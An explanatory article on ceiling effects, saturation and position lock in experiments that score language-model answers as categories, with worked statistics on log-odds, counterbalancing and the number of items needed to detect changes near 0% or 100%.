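# Ceiling effects when language models answer in categories

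## Categorical answers, conditions and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when so many measurements are at the top of a scale that the scale can no longer register an increase. A floor effect is the same thing at the bottom. Both occur in exams that are too easy or too hard. They also occur in experiments on language models, because many of these experiments record each answer as one of a few categories (yes or no, refuse or comply) and compare how often a category occurs under two versions of the set-up. If the model gives the same answer nearly every time under both versions, the answers vary too little for the comparison to be informative.

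In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) could stand in for human participants. They started from the 28 studies of Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. They dropped 14 that a text-only model could not take, mostly because the studies used pictures or compared countries, and ran the other 14 about 1,000 times each. They could analyse eight of these, but not the other six as planned, because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question on which the analysis depended. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to questions of taste, politics and morals as if each had one right answer. They acknowledge that the 99% threshold is arbitrary.

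They then asked the same questions again with the answer options in reverse order. The table shows the share of runs that produced the dominant answer for each order.

| Question | Dominant answer | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own political orientation | Strongly conservative | 99.6% | 0% |
| A film star's kiss or $50, both certain | Kiss | 100% | 100% |
| A 1% chance of the kiss or of the $50 | Kiss | 100% | 54% |
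| Push a man in front of a trolley to save five? | Impermissible | 100% | over 99% |
| Sign a release for a supermarket commercial? | Sign | 99.7% | 92% |
| Travel to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item? | Go | 100% | 100% |
| The same discount on an expensive item? | Go | 100% | over 99% |
| Blame for a harmful side effect | A lot | 100% | 94% |
| Praise for a helpful side effect | A lot | 99.2% | 3.5% |

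When the order of the options was reversed, six of the nine answers still appeared in at least 90% of runs. The political answer changed from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal", which 99.3% of runs now gave. Each was the last option in its list, so a unanimous answer can result from the answer format. The trolley answer seems more robust, since it stayed at 100% over 982 runs in which the prompt described the respondent with a random mix of age, race, religion and education.

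### Whether newer models do the same

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still sometimes do this. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran the same 14 studies on GPT-4o and three small open models at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. GPT-4o's answers gave no computable effect in five studies at temperature 0.1, one at 0.5, and none at 1.0, the setting Park and colleagues had used. For Mistral 7B, the number fell from nine at 0.1 to none at 0.5.

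Even when the statistic can be computed, it can mislead. Most of these studies report Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, so a standard deviation near zero inflates d. Saynova and colleagues found values as high as 21.6. The largest d that Park and colleagues list for human participants in these studies is 2.5, from the original trolley experiment. Near-uniform answers can therefore hide a difference between two conditions if the model gives the same answer in both, or exaggerate it if the answers differ.

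Results from 2026 are mixed. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 artificial respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and asked each 15 attitude questions. GPT-5-mini's answers kept 0.615 of the human variance and Gemini 2.5 Flash's kept 0.872, so the artificial respondents were far from unanimous. But about seven tenths of that spread was predictable from the personas in the prompts, and running the same persona again added variation equal to only 12% of the part of human answers that the persona leaves unexplained. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, re-ran classic psychology experiments, mainly on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, and found complete saturation in an experiment on how receiving a favour affects agreement to a costly request. The model agreed 100% of the time when a sentence in the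 prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and about 0% when a sentence described it as sceptical, whether or not the person asking had done it a favour first. None of these three models is a 2026 flagship, and how often the flagships behave this way is an open question.

The cause is also unsettled. Park and colleagues suggested the training data, the later fine-tuning, or filters that OpenAI applied to inputs and outputs. Some evidence points to the fine-tuning. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which drew 200 answers for each scenario, instruction-tuned models varied less than people did, while untuned base models varied more. The base models also gave many more invalid answers, so some of their variety may be noise. Suchecki and Florès warn against concluding that fine-tuning on human feedback produced the narrowing in their own data.

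### The terms

An **item** is one question or scenario put to the model, such as the choice between kiss and cash in the film-star study. A **condition** is one version of the set-up being compared. In that study, the certain prize is one condition and the 1% chance is another. Two prompt wordings, two fine-tuned models or two reasoning settings would also be conditions. A **response category** is one of the fixed classes into which the experimenter sorts the answers, such as kiss or cash. An **item category** is a group of items on one theme, such as all the moral dilemmas in a test, that the experimenter analyses separately.

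The **ceiling** is the top of the measured range, where nearly all answers fall in one response category, and the **floor** is the bottom. With two categories, the same result can be called either one depending on which category is counted, since 100% "impermissible" is 0% "permissible". A measure is **saturated** when it is so close to either end that changes in the model's tendency barely alter the recorded answers. **Headroom** is the distance from the baseline rate to the end of the scale towards which an effect would move it, so it depends on the direction of the effect. When the model signs the release form in 99.7% of runs, a condition that encourages signing has 0.3 percentage points of headroom and one that discourages it has 99.7.

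### Tendency, category and log-odds

Given an item under a particular condition, the model answers "kiss" with some probability p, and the data file records a single draw. If that draw is "kiss", the file shows the same word whether p was 0.7 or 0.9999. An experimenter who wants to know whether a condition changed the model is asking about p, which the recorded category measures only indirectly and rather coarsely.

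Rates are an awkward scale for p because they run out at 0 and 1. The log-odds, or logit, of a rate does not:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 95% has 2.94, and a rate of 99% has 4.60. Rates below 50% mirror these, so 5% has log-odds of −2.94. Going from 95% to 99% adds four percentage points to the rate and 1.65 to the log-odds. Starting from 50%, the same increase in log-odds raises the rate to 84%.

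For a model that answers with a single letter, this scale also follows from how the model picks its words. The model computes a raw score z for every possible next token, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. With two options A and B, and everything else ruled out, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((z_A − z_B)/T), so that

logit(p_A) = (z_A − z_B) / T

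Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. An option that wins 95% of the time at temperature 1.0 wins 99.7% of the time at 0.5, and at 0.1 it loses about once in six trillion draws. That is enough to account for the pattern in GPT-4o: a low temperature can manufacture a ceiling out of a moderate preference. (A model that reasons at length before it answers has no single pair of scores to subtract. The log-odds of its final answers still describe how often it ends up in each category.)

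An observed rate of 100% or 0% has no finite log-odds. In the trolley study, every GPT-3.5 run judged it impermissible to push the man, while 36% of runs judged it permissible to divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. The difference is clear and goes in the same direction as in people, but its size on the log-odds scale can't be calculated from these rates because 0% of runs judged pushing permissible.

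### What counts as one piece of evidence

A thousand runs of one question are a large sample of answers to that question only. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* compares the practice to asking the same participant repeatedly instead of different participants. If the claim is about refusals or moral judgement in general, the independent units are usually the items, and more runs of an item only make the estimate of that item's p more precise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that, for programming problems, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval of the median model's score by only 14%. Repeats are the right unit when the claim concerns one fixed prompt, such as a system message that a company is about to deploy.

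Bose describes the 41,904 rows in the released data as model calls and does not treat them as independent samples. Bose also notes that the results on framing rest on one textbook scenario and one invented one.

### Three readings of "no difference"

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 20 requests under one condition and 19 of 20 under another. The conditions may not differ, or the model's tendency to refuse may have changed in a range where the refusal rate hardly does. Log-odds of 5 and 8, for example, correspond to refusal rates of 99.3% and 99.97%, and twenty requests will almost always look the same under both. A third possibility is that the refusal rate differs substantially, but there are too few requests to show it. If a condition lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 90%, the model would still refuse 19 or 20 of twenty requests 39% of the time, even assuming that all requests behave alike.

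A blunt scale and a shortage of items differ only in degree, since enough items would in principle reveal any difference. Adding items is enough when the rate is 90%, but at 99.9% it makes more sense to change the question or the way the answer is recorded.

All three readings turn up in published results. The film-star study is the clearest instance of a hidden difference. In the original order both conditions stood at 100%, as if the odds of winning made no difference to GPT-3.5. With cash listed first, the model still chose the certain kiss in 520 runs out of 520, but it chose the 1% chance of a kiss in only 281. A true rate of 99% would yield 520 out of 520 only about once in 190 attempts, so the gap is very probably more than 4 on the log-odds scale. Park and colleagues suspect that the model favoured whichever option came first. If that preference shifted the log-odds equally in both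 conditions, the gap also existed in the original order and the ceiling hid it. The data cannot exclude the possibility that the gap exists only in the reversed order. In the discount study, both conditions stayed at or above 99% in either order, where human participants in Many Labs 2 had split 49% against 32%, so these runs cannot show whether GPT-3.5 distinguishes the two cases.

Bose reports a case which suggests that an effect is absent rather than hidden by a ceiling. In the framing experiment, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and their choices shift by around 50 percentage points when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Under a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120B almost always took the sure option in both versions, with a difference of 2 points. When the prompt announced that this was a framing experiment, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the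 time in one version and 37.5% in the other. The ceiling may have hidden a real sensitivity to framing, or the model may have reproduced a textbook result that the prompt had named. When the prompt instead described the model as sceptical, without mentioning the experiment, both rates fell to about 50%. That left room for a large difference, but the difference on the textbook scenario was still only 3.7 points. With about 160 answers per cell, the uncertainty is about 11 points either way, so there may be a small effect, but not one close to the human effect. This is good evidence but not proof, because describing the model as sceptical is itself a change to the prompt.

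The same paper is less convincing on the sunk-cost effect, the habit of continuing a failing project because of money already spent. Bose reports differences of exactly 0.000 in nine of twelve cells and concludes that the effect is absent. But rates in the middle of the scale would almost never match exactly in nine cells. It is more likely that the model chose to stop every time in those cells, because the scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was cheaper. With answers at that floor, the effect of past spending is unknown.

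### Ceilings between conditions and saturated benchmarks

Researchers also speak of saturation when the best models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, so that it can no longer rank them. Saturation affects comparisons between models on questions with right answers, and it happens because models improve. When one model is compared under two conditions, a ceiling can occur without right answers or any improvement in the model. It can occur at either end of the scale the first time a test is used, even on items that separate other models well.

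An average well below the maximum doesn't rule out a ceiling effect either. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a given model solved about 80% of the programming problems either on all five attempts or on none. A model can score 60% on such a test while most individual items are already at the top or bottom of their range.

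## Checking whether a model's answers are saturated

Before an answer is recorded, the model assigns a score to each possible token, a sampling rule picks one, and a scorer puts the reply into a response category. Variation can disappear at any step, so an experimenter who finds only identical answers needs to know which step made them identical.

### From label scores to a recorded category

When a model answers with a single letter at temperature 1.0, the gap between its scores for A and B equals the log-odds of A over B. Gaps of 5 and 8 under two conditions therefore give A probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%, as in the earlier refusal example. The odds of A rise twentyfold between the conditions, from about 150:1 to about 3,000:1, but an experimenter who samples 20 answers under each has an 87% chance of seeing only A. On average, the first B appears after about 150 answers with the smaller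 gap and about 3,000 with the larger.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, loses even more information. With a gap of 0.1, the model answers A 52.5% of the time when sampling at temperature 1.0, but every time under greedy decoding, just as it would with a gap of 8. If the gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the recorded rate drops from 100% to 0% although the model's preference has hardly changed. Repeating an item under greedy decoding therefore adds no information, and identical answers are not evidence of a strong preference.

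Models don't always decode greedily when temperature 0 is requested. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models, each served through an online provider, to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a cheese. When Parikh repeated the questions at temperature 0, the answers of 47 models were about as varied as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Parikh counted a model's answers as less varied only if the number of distinct answers, divided by the number of runs, fell by at least 0.05. A model that already gave the same answer nearly every time could not show a drop that large, so the setting may have worked for some of the 47. Experimenters should therefore measure how much the answers vary rather than rely on the temperature requested.

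Some providers expose token probabilities, so the experimenter can read the probability of each label without sampling. This keeps far more information, but a common processing step can make the result look more saturated than it is. Suppose A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.006, while other tokens, such as the first word of "It depends", share the remaining 0.394. Renormalising (dividing each label's probability by the sum of the two) gives 0.99 and 0.01, so an answer that the model would have given 60% of the time appears as 99%. The odds of A against B are still 100 to 1, and their log-odds are still 4.6.

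Renormalising can also hide a change. If the two labels have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003 under a second condition, the renormalised figures are again 0.99 and 0.01, even though the model is now half as likely to answer with either label. Reporting the probability outside the labels reveals such a change.

When a person, a program or another model scores free-text replies, the scoring scheme can create a ceiling of its own. Suppose a scheme has two categories, "refused" and "complied", and counts partial answers as refusals. If a model refuses outright 70% of the time, answers partly 28% of the time and complies fully 2% of the time, its measured refusal rate is 98%. If another condition lowers outright refusals to 40% and raises partial answers to 58%, the measured rate is still 98%. More items or more runs won't reveal the change, because the scheme counts both kinds of reply as refusals.

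A scorer can also make replies look uniform when they are not. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas without a right answer and asked for a single letter. Their first program accepted an A or B from anywhere in the reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 39 replies, for example by saying it could not reduce the choice to A or B, and the program extracted a letter from each of these refusals. As a result, the model seemed to favour one letter regardless of the answer it stood for. When Won and colleagues accepted only replies that began with a letter, 13 valid replies remained on this dilemma and the apparent preference disappeared. They could make this correction because they had kept the full replies.

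### What training and reasoning do to the spread

Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) narrowed the answers more than any other training stage Parikh could compare. Parikh put the 96 questions to successive checkpoints of three open models, which answered in one word of their own rather than choosing between labels. Parikh collected 20 answers per question and calculated their entropy, which is 0 bits when all answers are the same and 1 bit when they are split evenly between two. In OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 1.15 after preference training and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. The pattern was similar in OLMo 3 7B, where fine-tuning lowered entropy from 3.04 to 1.87, and weaker in Tülu 3 8B, where it fell from 3.92 to 2.93 and then stayed about level.

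Part of the drop occurs because base models give more invalid answers. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to about six popular answers per category. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the most common answer among the 105 models ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but its share of the probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the base model's existing preferences.

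Later training can also widen the spread of a model's answers. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs for 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2, which DeepSeek trained further from the same base, did so for only 7. Post-training alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a model's answers will be saturated.

Label probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written an argument for A, it will usually give A a much higher probability than B, so the probabilities look saturated even if the model argues for B in four runs out of ten. Detecting this variation requires repeating the complete run, with new reasoning each time.

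There is some evidence that reasoning makes answers more conventional. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave answers closer to those of other models when it was on. Answers given with reasoning were on average (geometric mean) about 1.5 times as common among the other models' answers as those given without. These results measure agreement between models rather than how often one model repeats itself, but the two were strongly correlated across the 105 models (r = 0.85).

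### A study in which nearly every item was saturated

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether a regularity in human surveys also holds for a language model. Under this equality, the share of people who give different answers to two questions does not depend on which question comes first. For example, in September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and varied which of the two came first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Earlier researchers had found that the equality held approximately in 72 datasets.

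Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were copies with the names changed (such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown instead of Clinton and Gore), and five were new. Kang read the label probabilities for the first question, inserted each possible answer into the conversation, and read the probabilities for the second question after each. Doing this in both question orders gave six measurements per pair. For the 13 pairs with the labels A and B, Kang also swapped which answer each label stood for, which gave twelve measurements per pair.

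Kang fixed a rule for saturation before running the study. An item (here, a pair of questions) counts as saturated if one of the two labels has a renormalised probability above 0.99 in more than half of its measurements. With a plain instruction to answer, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, and seven of them were saturated. The persona changed some answers, but the share of measurements above 0.99 on these eight pairs was 78% without it and 79% with it.

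Almost all of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which made them nearly useless for the original purpose, and Kang found no sign that a measurement fault was the cause. Tokens other than the two labels had at most about two ten-millionths of the probability, so renormalising made practically no difference. On the few pairs that Kang checked by sampling, the sampled answers agreed with the probabilities. The result resembles the "correct answer" effect in GPT-3.5, but Kang observed it directly in the probabilities rather than inferring it from repeated answers.

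Saturated answers undermine the test. If a model answers yes to both questions with near certainty in either order, its two answers almost never differ, and the equality holds automatically. Kang found that five of the 18 pairs satisfied the equality under the plain instruction. In three of the five, the order of the questions had almost no effect on any answer, so these three pairs are weak evidence that the model behaves as people do.

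Saturated answers were not always stable. When Kang swapped the labels, the conclusion about the equality changed for four of the 13 pairs. On the Clinton–Gore pair, the probability that the two answers differed changed by −0.56 between question orders under one assignment of labels and by +0.92 under the other. The average, +0.18, describes neither result. On another pair, the difference between question orders went from −0.01 to −1.00 when Kang added the persona. A change in the prompt can therefore move a saturated answer from one end of the scale to the other, while a change too small to do that barely affects it.

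Kang tested one model with 4 billion parameters on 18 pairs of English questions, using one way of reading answers. Kang attributes the saturation to this combination, not to instruction-tuned models in general. Kang names post-training, a built-in preference for one of the labels, and strong opinions on these particular questions as possible causes, but the study was not designed to tell them apart.

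### When saturation looks like indifference

Swapping the labels and averaging the results, as Kang did, is a standard precaution called counterbalancing. It keeps a preference for one label from being mistaken for a preference for one answer. But if that preference is strong enough, the average conceals it. A model that always picks the first option will choose each answer in half of the runs, because each answer comes first half of the time. The resulting 50% looks like indifference and seems to leave as much headroom as possible in both directions, even though the model is at 0% or 100% within each order.

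Won and colleagues call this position lock. They posed their 18 dilemmas in Korean, 40 times to each model, and swapped the labels in 20 of the runs. On a dilemma that set fairness against the greater total benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, so on average it chose each side exactly 50% of the time. An indifferent model would give the same letter 40 times in a row about once in 550 billion attempts, so tabulating the two orders separately makes it easy to tell position lock from indifference. GPT-3.5's answers about its political orientation also flipped with the order of the options, and averaging them would likewise have made the model look evenly divided.

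A strong position effect can shrink the measured difference between conditions. Suppose the content of an answer contributes v to its log-odds, and its position adds b when it comes first and subtracts b when it comes second. The counterbalanced rate is then the average of the rates at v + b and v − b. Without a position effect, increasing v from 0 to 1 raises the rate from 50% to 73%. With b = 6, the rate rises only to 50.3%. Averaging the two log-odds instead of the two rates would recover the full change, but if all 20 answers within each order are the same, the estimated log-odds are infinite and can't be averaged.

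Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as position-locked if a model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9, while the other six models were locked on between 0 and 4. Some locks could occur by chance. With 20 runs per order, a model that picked A or B at random would have a 41% chance of a majority for A, the same for B, and an 18% chance of a tie. It would therefore have the same majority in both orders with a probability of 2 × 0.412², or 34%, which is about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Sonnet's 9 could well be chance, but 11 or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The majority rule is also rather crude, because it treats a split of 11 to 9 like one of 20 to 0. Won and colleagues suggest testing the letter counts of each item directly, which would make better use of the same data.

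The low overall averages, which had made Opus look undecided, came mainly from the locked dilemmas. On an index that is 0 when a model splits evenly on every dilemma and 1 when it is unanimous on every one, Opus scored 0.34 overall and 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it was not locked. Sonnet scored 0.48 overall and 0.87 on its nine unlocked dilemmas. The higher scores cover only a selection of dilemmas, so they can't replace the overall ones.

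Position lock also depended on how Won and colleagues accessed the model. Opus was locked on 11 dilemmas through Claude Code (Anthropic's command-line client), on 7 through the API, and on 4 through the API with reasoning at maximum effort. DeepSeek was locked on 18 through a client that left it little room to reason, and on 4 through an API connection that allowed reasoning.

There is little evidence that reasoning reduces position lock. Reasoning was off both in Claude Code and in the first API test, so it can't explain the drop from 11 to 7. Even at maximum effort, Opus reasoned in only 127 of 720 runs. Won and colleagues also varied the effort setting on a later model, Claude Opus 5, using English versions of the dilemmas. The share of runs with reasoning rose from 0 to 22%, and position lock did not change. But at the lowest setting this model was locked on only one of 18 dilemmas, so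 reasoning could hardly have reduced it further.

### A screening procedure

A pilot run on only some of the items can reveal most of these problems before the main experiment. Each item should be tested several times under every condition, because a single answer can't show how much the answers to that item vary.

1. Keep the full replies, and give refusals and unreadable answers a category of their own. In the first API test, Opus declined to choose in 74 of 720 runs, and a scorer that forces every reply into A or B would have hidden this.
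2. Tabulate the answers by item, condition and label order.
3. Count the items that never vary, first within each cell of the table and then across all cells.
4. Compare these counts with a threshold chosen in advance, and report how they change under a stricter and a looser one.

The invented figures below show what we can learn from the table. Each cell gives the number of times out of 20 that the model chose a particular answer, X.

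| Item | Condition 1, X first | Condition 1, X second | Condition 2, X first | Condition 2, X second | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | At the ceiling under both conditions |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Position lock |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 12 | Divided, with room to move either way |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | At opposite ends under the two conditions |

Averaged over items and orders, X gets 75% of answers under condition 1 and 51% under condition 2. Neither average looks saturated, but three of the four items give unanimous answers in every cell, and the entire difference comes from item 4. Only item 1 gives the same answer in every cell. Items 1 and 2 could hide a real change in the model's tendency. Item 4 shows a very large effect, but we can't tell how large it is on the log-odds scale.

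The number of runs limits how much a unanimous cell can establish. At 95% confidence, twenty identical answers out of twenty are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. Showing by sampling alone that the rate is above 99% takes 299 identical answers. Where label probabilities are available and the model doesn't reason before answering, reading them takes much less computation than repeated sampling. Comparing them with some complete replies is still worthwhile because, as Kang notes, earlier researchers found cases in which the most probable first token did not match the answer the model went on to write.

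### How arbitrary the thresholds are

Psychometricians conventionally say that a test has a ceiling or floor effect if 15% of the people taking it get the best or worst possible score, respectively. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, applied this threshold to the human scores on a common-sense test that they used to compare people with versions of GPT-3. They set the worst score at chance level. The 61 human participants answered 320 yes/no questions, divided into 16 groups of 20 by type of relation. The test as a whole showed neither effect, but three groups showed a ceiling effect (order of sizes, order of intensities, and cause and effect), and the group on whether one thing is part of another showed a floor effect.

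Collier and colleagues call the 15% threshold common but give no reason for it. The threshold is also harder to reach on a longer test. If every participant answers each question correctly with the same probability, 15% of them will get a perfect score on 20 questions when that probability is 91%. On 320 questions, it would have to be 99.4%. A small group of questions can therefore fail the criterion while the full test passes, even if the questions in the group are no easier than the rest.

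Studies of language models have tended to use a 99% threshold instead, but they apply it to different quantities. Park and colleagues applied it to the share of runs that gave the same answer. Kang applied it to label probabilities and required more than half of the measurements to exceed it. Neither version can be converted into the psychometric 15% rule, because that rule concerns the share of people whose total score is at the extreme, while the 99% is a share of one model's answers to one question. One model under one condition is more like a single participant, so there is no obvious group of which 15% could be at the ceiling.

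Because the threshold is arbitrary, it is worth trying several, as Kang did by testing 0.975 and 0.95 as well as 0.99. Under the plain instruction, the number of saturated pairs was 17 at 0.99 and 18 at both lower thresholds. With the persona, it was seven at all three, so the choice made very little difference here. If the count had gone from 5 to 15, the conclusion would have depended on the threshold, and readers would have needed both numbers to judge it.

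A threshold can still mislead if it ignores the purpose of the experiment. An item with a baseline of 97% passes a 99% screen, but it cannot rise by five percentage points. It therefore makes more sense to start with the smallest effect that would matter and its direction, then check whether each item has room for it. The 99% rule remains useful as a quick warning and for comparison with other studies.

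### An index for saturated benchmarks

Researchers who compare different models on a benchmark have a more elaborate measure. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took the highest score on each benchmark, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, and divided the difference between them by an estimate of its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

S = exp(−R²)

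Here m is the square root of the number of questions in the benchmark. The saturation index S is 1 when the two scores are equal and close to 0 when they are several standard errors apart. Akhtar and colleagues regard an S of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had an S of at least 0.9.

The usual formula for a standard error would use the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues used its square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the size of the largest ones would otherwise have dominated the results. This choice can greatly change S. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, S is 0.70 with the square root, just high enough to count as high saturation, but practically zero with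 the full number of questions.

Their own sensitivity checks support this. They had sorted the benchmarks into five saturation levels, from very low to very high. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed at the same level when they used the full number of questions, and 48% did when they used the third-best model instead of the fifth-best. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring level, and the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations around 0.9. So the index is fairly reliable for telling which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the count of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the settings. They also report that benchmarks with more questions tend to be less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because a larger m raises R and lowers S for the same pair of scores.

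The index is also a poor check for saturation in an experiment that compares two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models' scores are indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. The formula measures only whether the scores are indistinguishable, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models that all score 40% would receive an index of 1. If an experimenter entered the rates from two conditions instead, any two equal rates would also give an index of 1, even if both were 50%.

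## How much a ceiling shrinks a difference, and what it costs in sample size

If a condition shifts a model's log-odds by a fixed amount, the recorded rate moves less the closer it already is to 0% or 100%. A rate p with log-odds η equals 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the slope of this curve is p(1 − p). A small shift d in the log-odds therefore gives

change in rate ≈ p(1 − p) · d

A shift of 0.1 moves a rate of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, a rate of 95% by about half a point, and a rate of 99% by a tenth of a point.

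Random variation also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly. With n independent items in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates close to p is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the change in the rate by this standard error gives

signal / noise ≈ d · √( n · p(1 − p) / 2 )

To keep this ratio constant, n has to be proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). Detecting a small shift in log-odds therefore takes about five times as many items at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

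Converting the rates to log-odds before the analysis doesn't avoid the need for a larger sample. The conversion enlarges differences near the ceiling, but the standard error of an estimated log-odds, about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)), also grows there, so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same.

### The number of items needed

The slope changes along the curve, so for larger shifts it is better to use both rates. The usual formula for two independent groups is

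n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of items per condition. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85. The table applies the formula to a shift of one log-odds unit, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. The larger figures are rounded.

| Starting rate | Rate after a drop of one unit | Items per condition | Rate after a rise of one unit | Items per condition |
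|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 66 | 73.1% | 66 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 76 | 91.6% | 140 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 120 | 96.1% | 270 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 220 | 98.1% | 540 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1,010 | 99.6% | 2,690 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 9,900 | 99.96% | 26,900 |

The direction of the shift matters because a drop moves the rate to a steeper part of the curve and a rise moves it to a flatter one. From 95%, a drop of one unit lowers the rate by 7.5 points, but a rise of one unit adds only 3.1. Even very large shifts are expensive when both rates are near the end of the scale. In the earlier refusal example, the log-odds went from 5 to 8, and detecting that takes about 1,360 requests per condition. (If the claim concerns a single fixed prompt, these figures refer to runs of that prompt instead of items.)

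An experimenter who saw a five-point effect at a baseline of 50% and plans for five points again at 99% will probably run far too few items. Power calculations often assume a fixed difference in percentage points, which takes fewer items to detect near a ceiling because there is less random variation. A drop from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 items per condition to detect, a drop from 95% to 90% about 430, and a drop from 99% to 94% about 210. But these drops correspond to 0.20, 0.75 and 1.84 log-odds units, so the model has to change nine times as much to produce the last one as the first.

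Published model comparisons show the same trade-off. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points at around 70%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points at around 89%. The first gap is 2.4 standard errors and the second is 2.2, so they are about equally strong evidence of a difference. On the log-odds scale, the 0.8-point gap is larger, at 0.085 against 0.062. Neither gap was significant after Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

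The sample-size formula treats the observed rates as normally distributed. Near a ceiling, this is reasonable only if enough answers fall in the rarer category. With 1,010 items at 99% and 97.3%, the expected numbers of such answers are about 10 and 27, which is enough. For a drop from 99% to 70%, the formula gives 21 items per condition, but the expected number of rare answers at 99% is then only 0.2. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value from the counts without a normal approximation, would detect this drop 73% of the time rather than 80%. It also needs roughly 12% more items than the table shows. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected answers in each category under each condition, which at 99% means 500 items.

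### When items differ from one another

The table also assumes that all items have the same p. If they don't, the average rate responds to a small shift in proportion to the average of p(1 − p) over the items, which equals

p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average rate and Var(p) is the variance of p between items. The more the items differ, the less the average moves. Suppose half of the items are at 99% and half at 1%. The average is 50%, but a drop of one log-odds unit on every item lowers it by only 1.2 points, compared with 23 points if every item were at 50%. If the experimenter drew a separate set of such items for each condition, detecting the drop would take about 29,600 items per condition.

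Running the same items under both conditions is much cheaper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each question and calculating the standard error from these differences. For two conditions A and B,

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 · Cov(x_A, x_B) / n

where x_A and x_B are an item's expected scores under the two conditions. The covariance is large when the items that are easy under one condition are also easy under the other. In Miller's example, expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. By this formula, pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12 (before dividing by n). Miller gives 1/9 instead of 1/12, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.

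Pairing reduces the number of items needed far more in the test with items at 99% and 1%. It removes the difference between the two kinds of item, which accounts for nearly all of the variance, so about 1,470 items are enough instead of 29,600. But pairing can't restore the sensitivity lost at the two ends of the scale. If every item were at 50%, 66 would be enough even without pairing.

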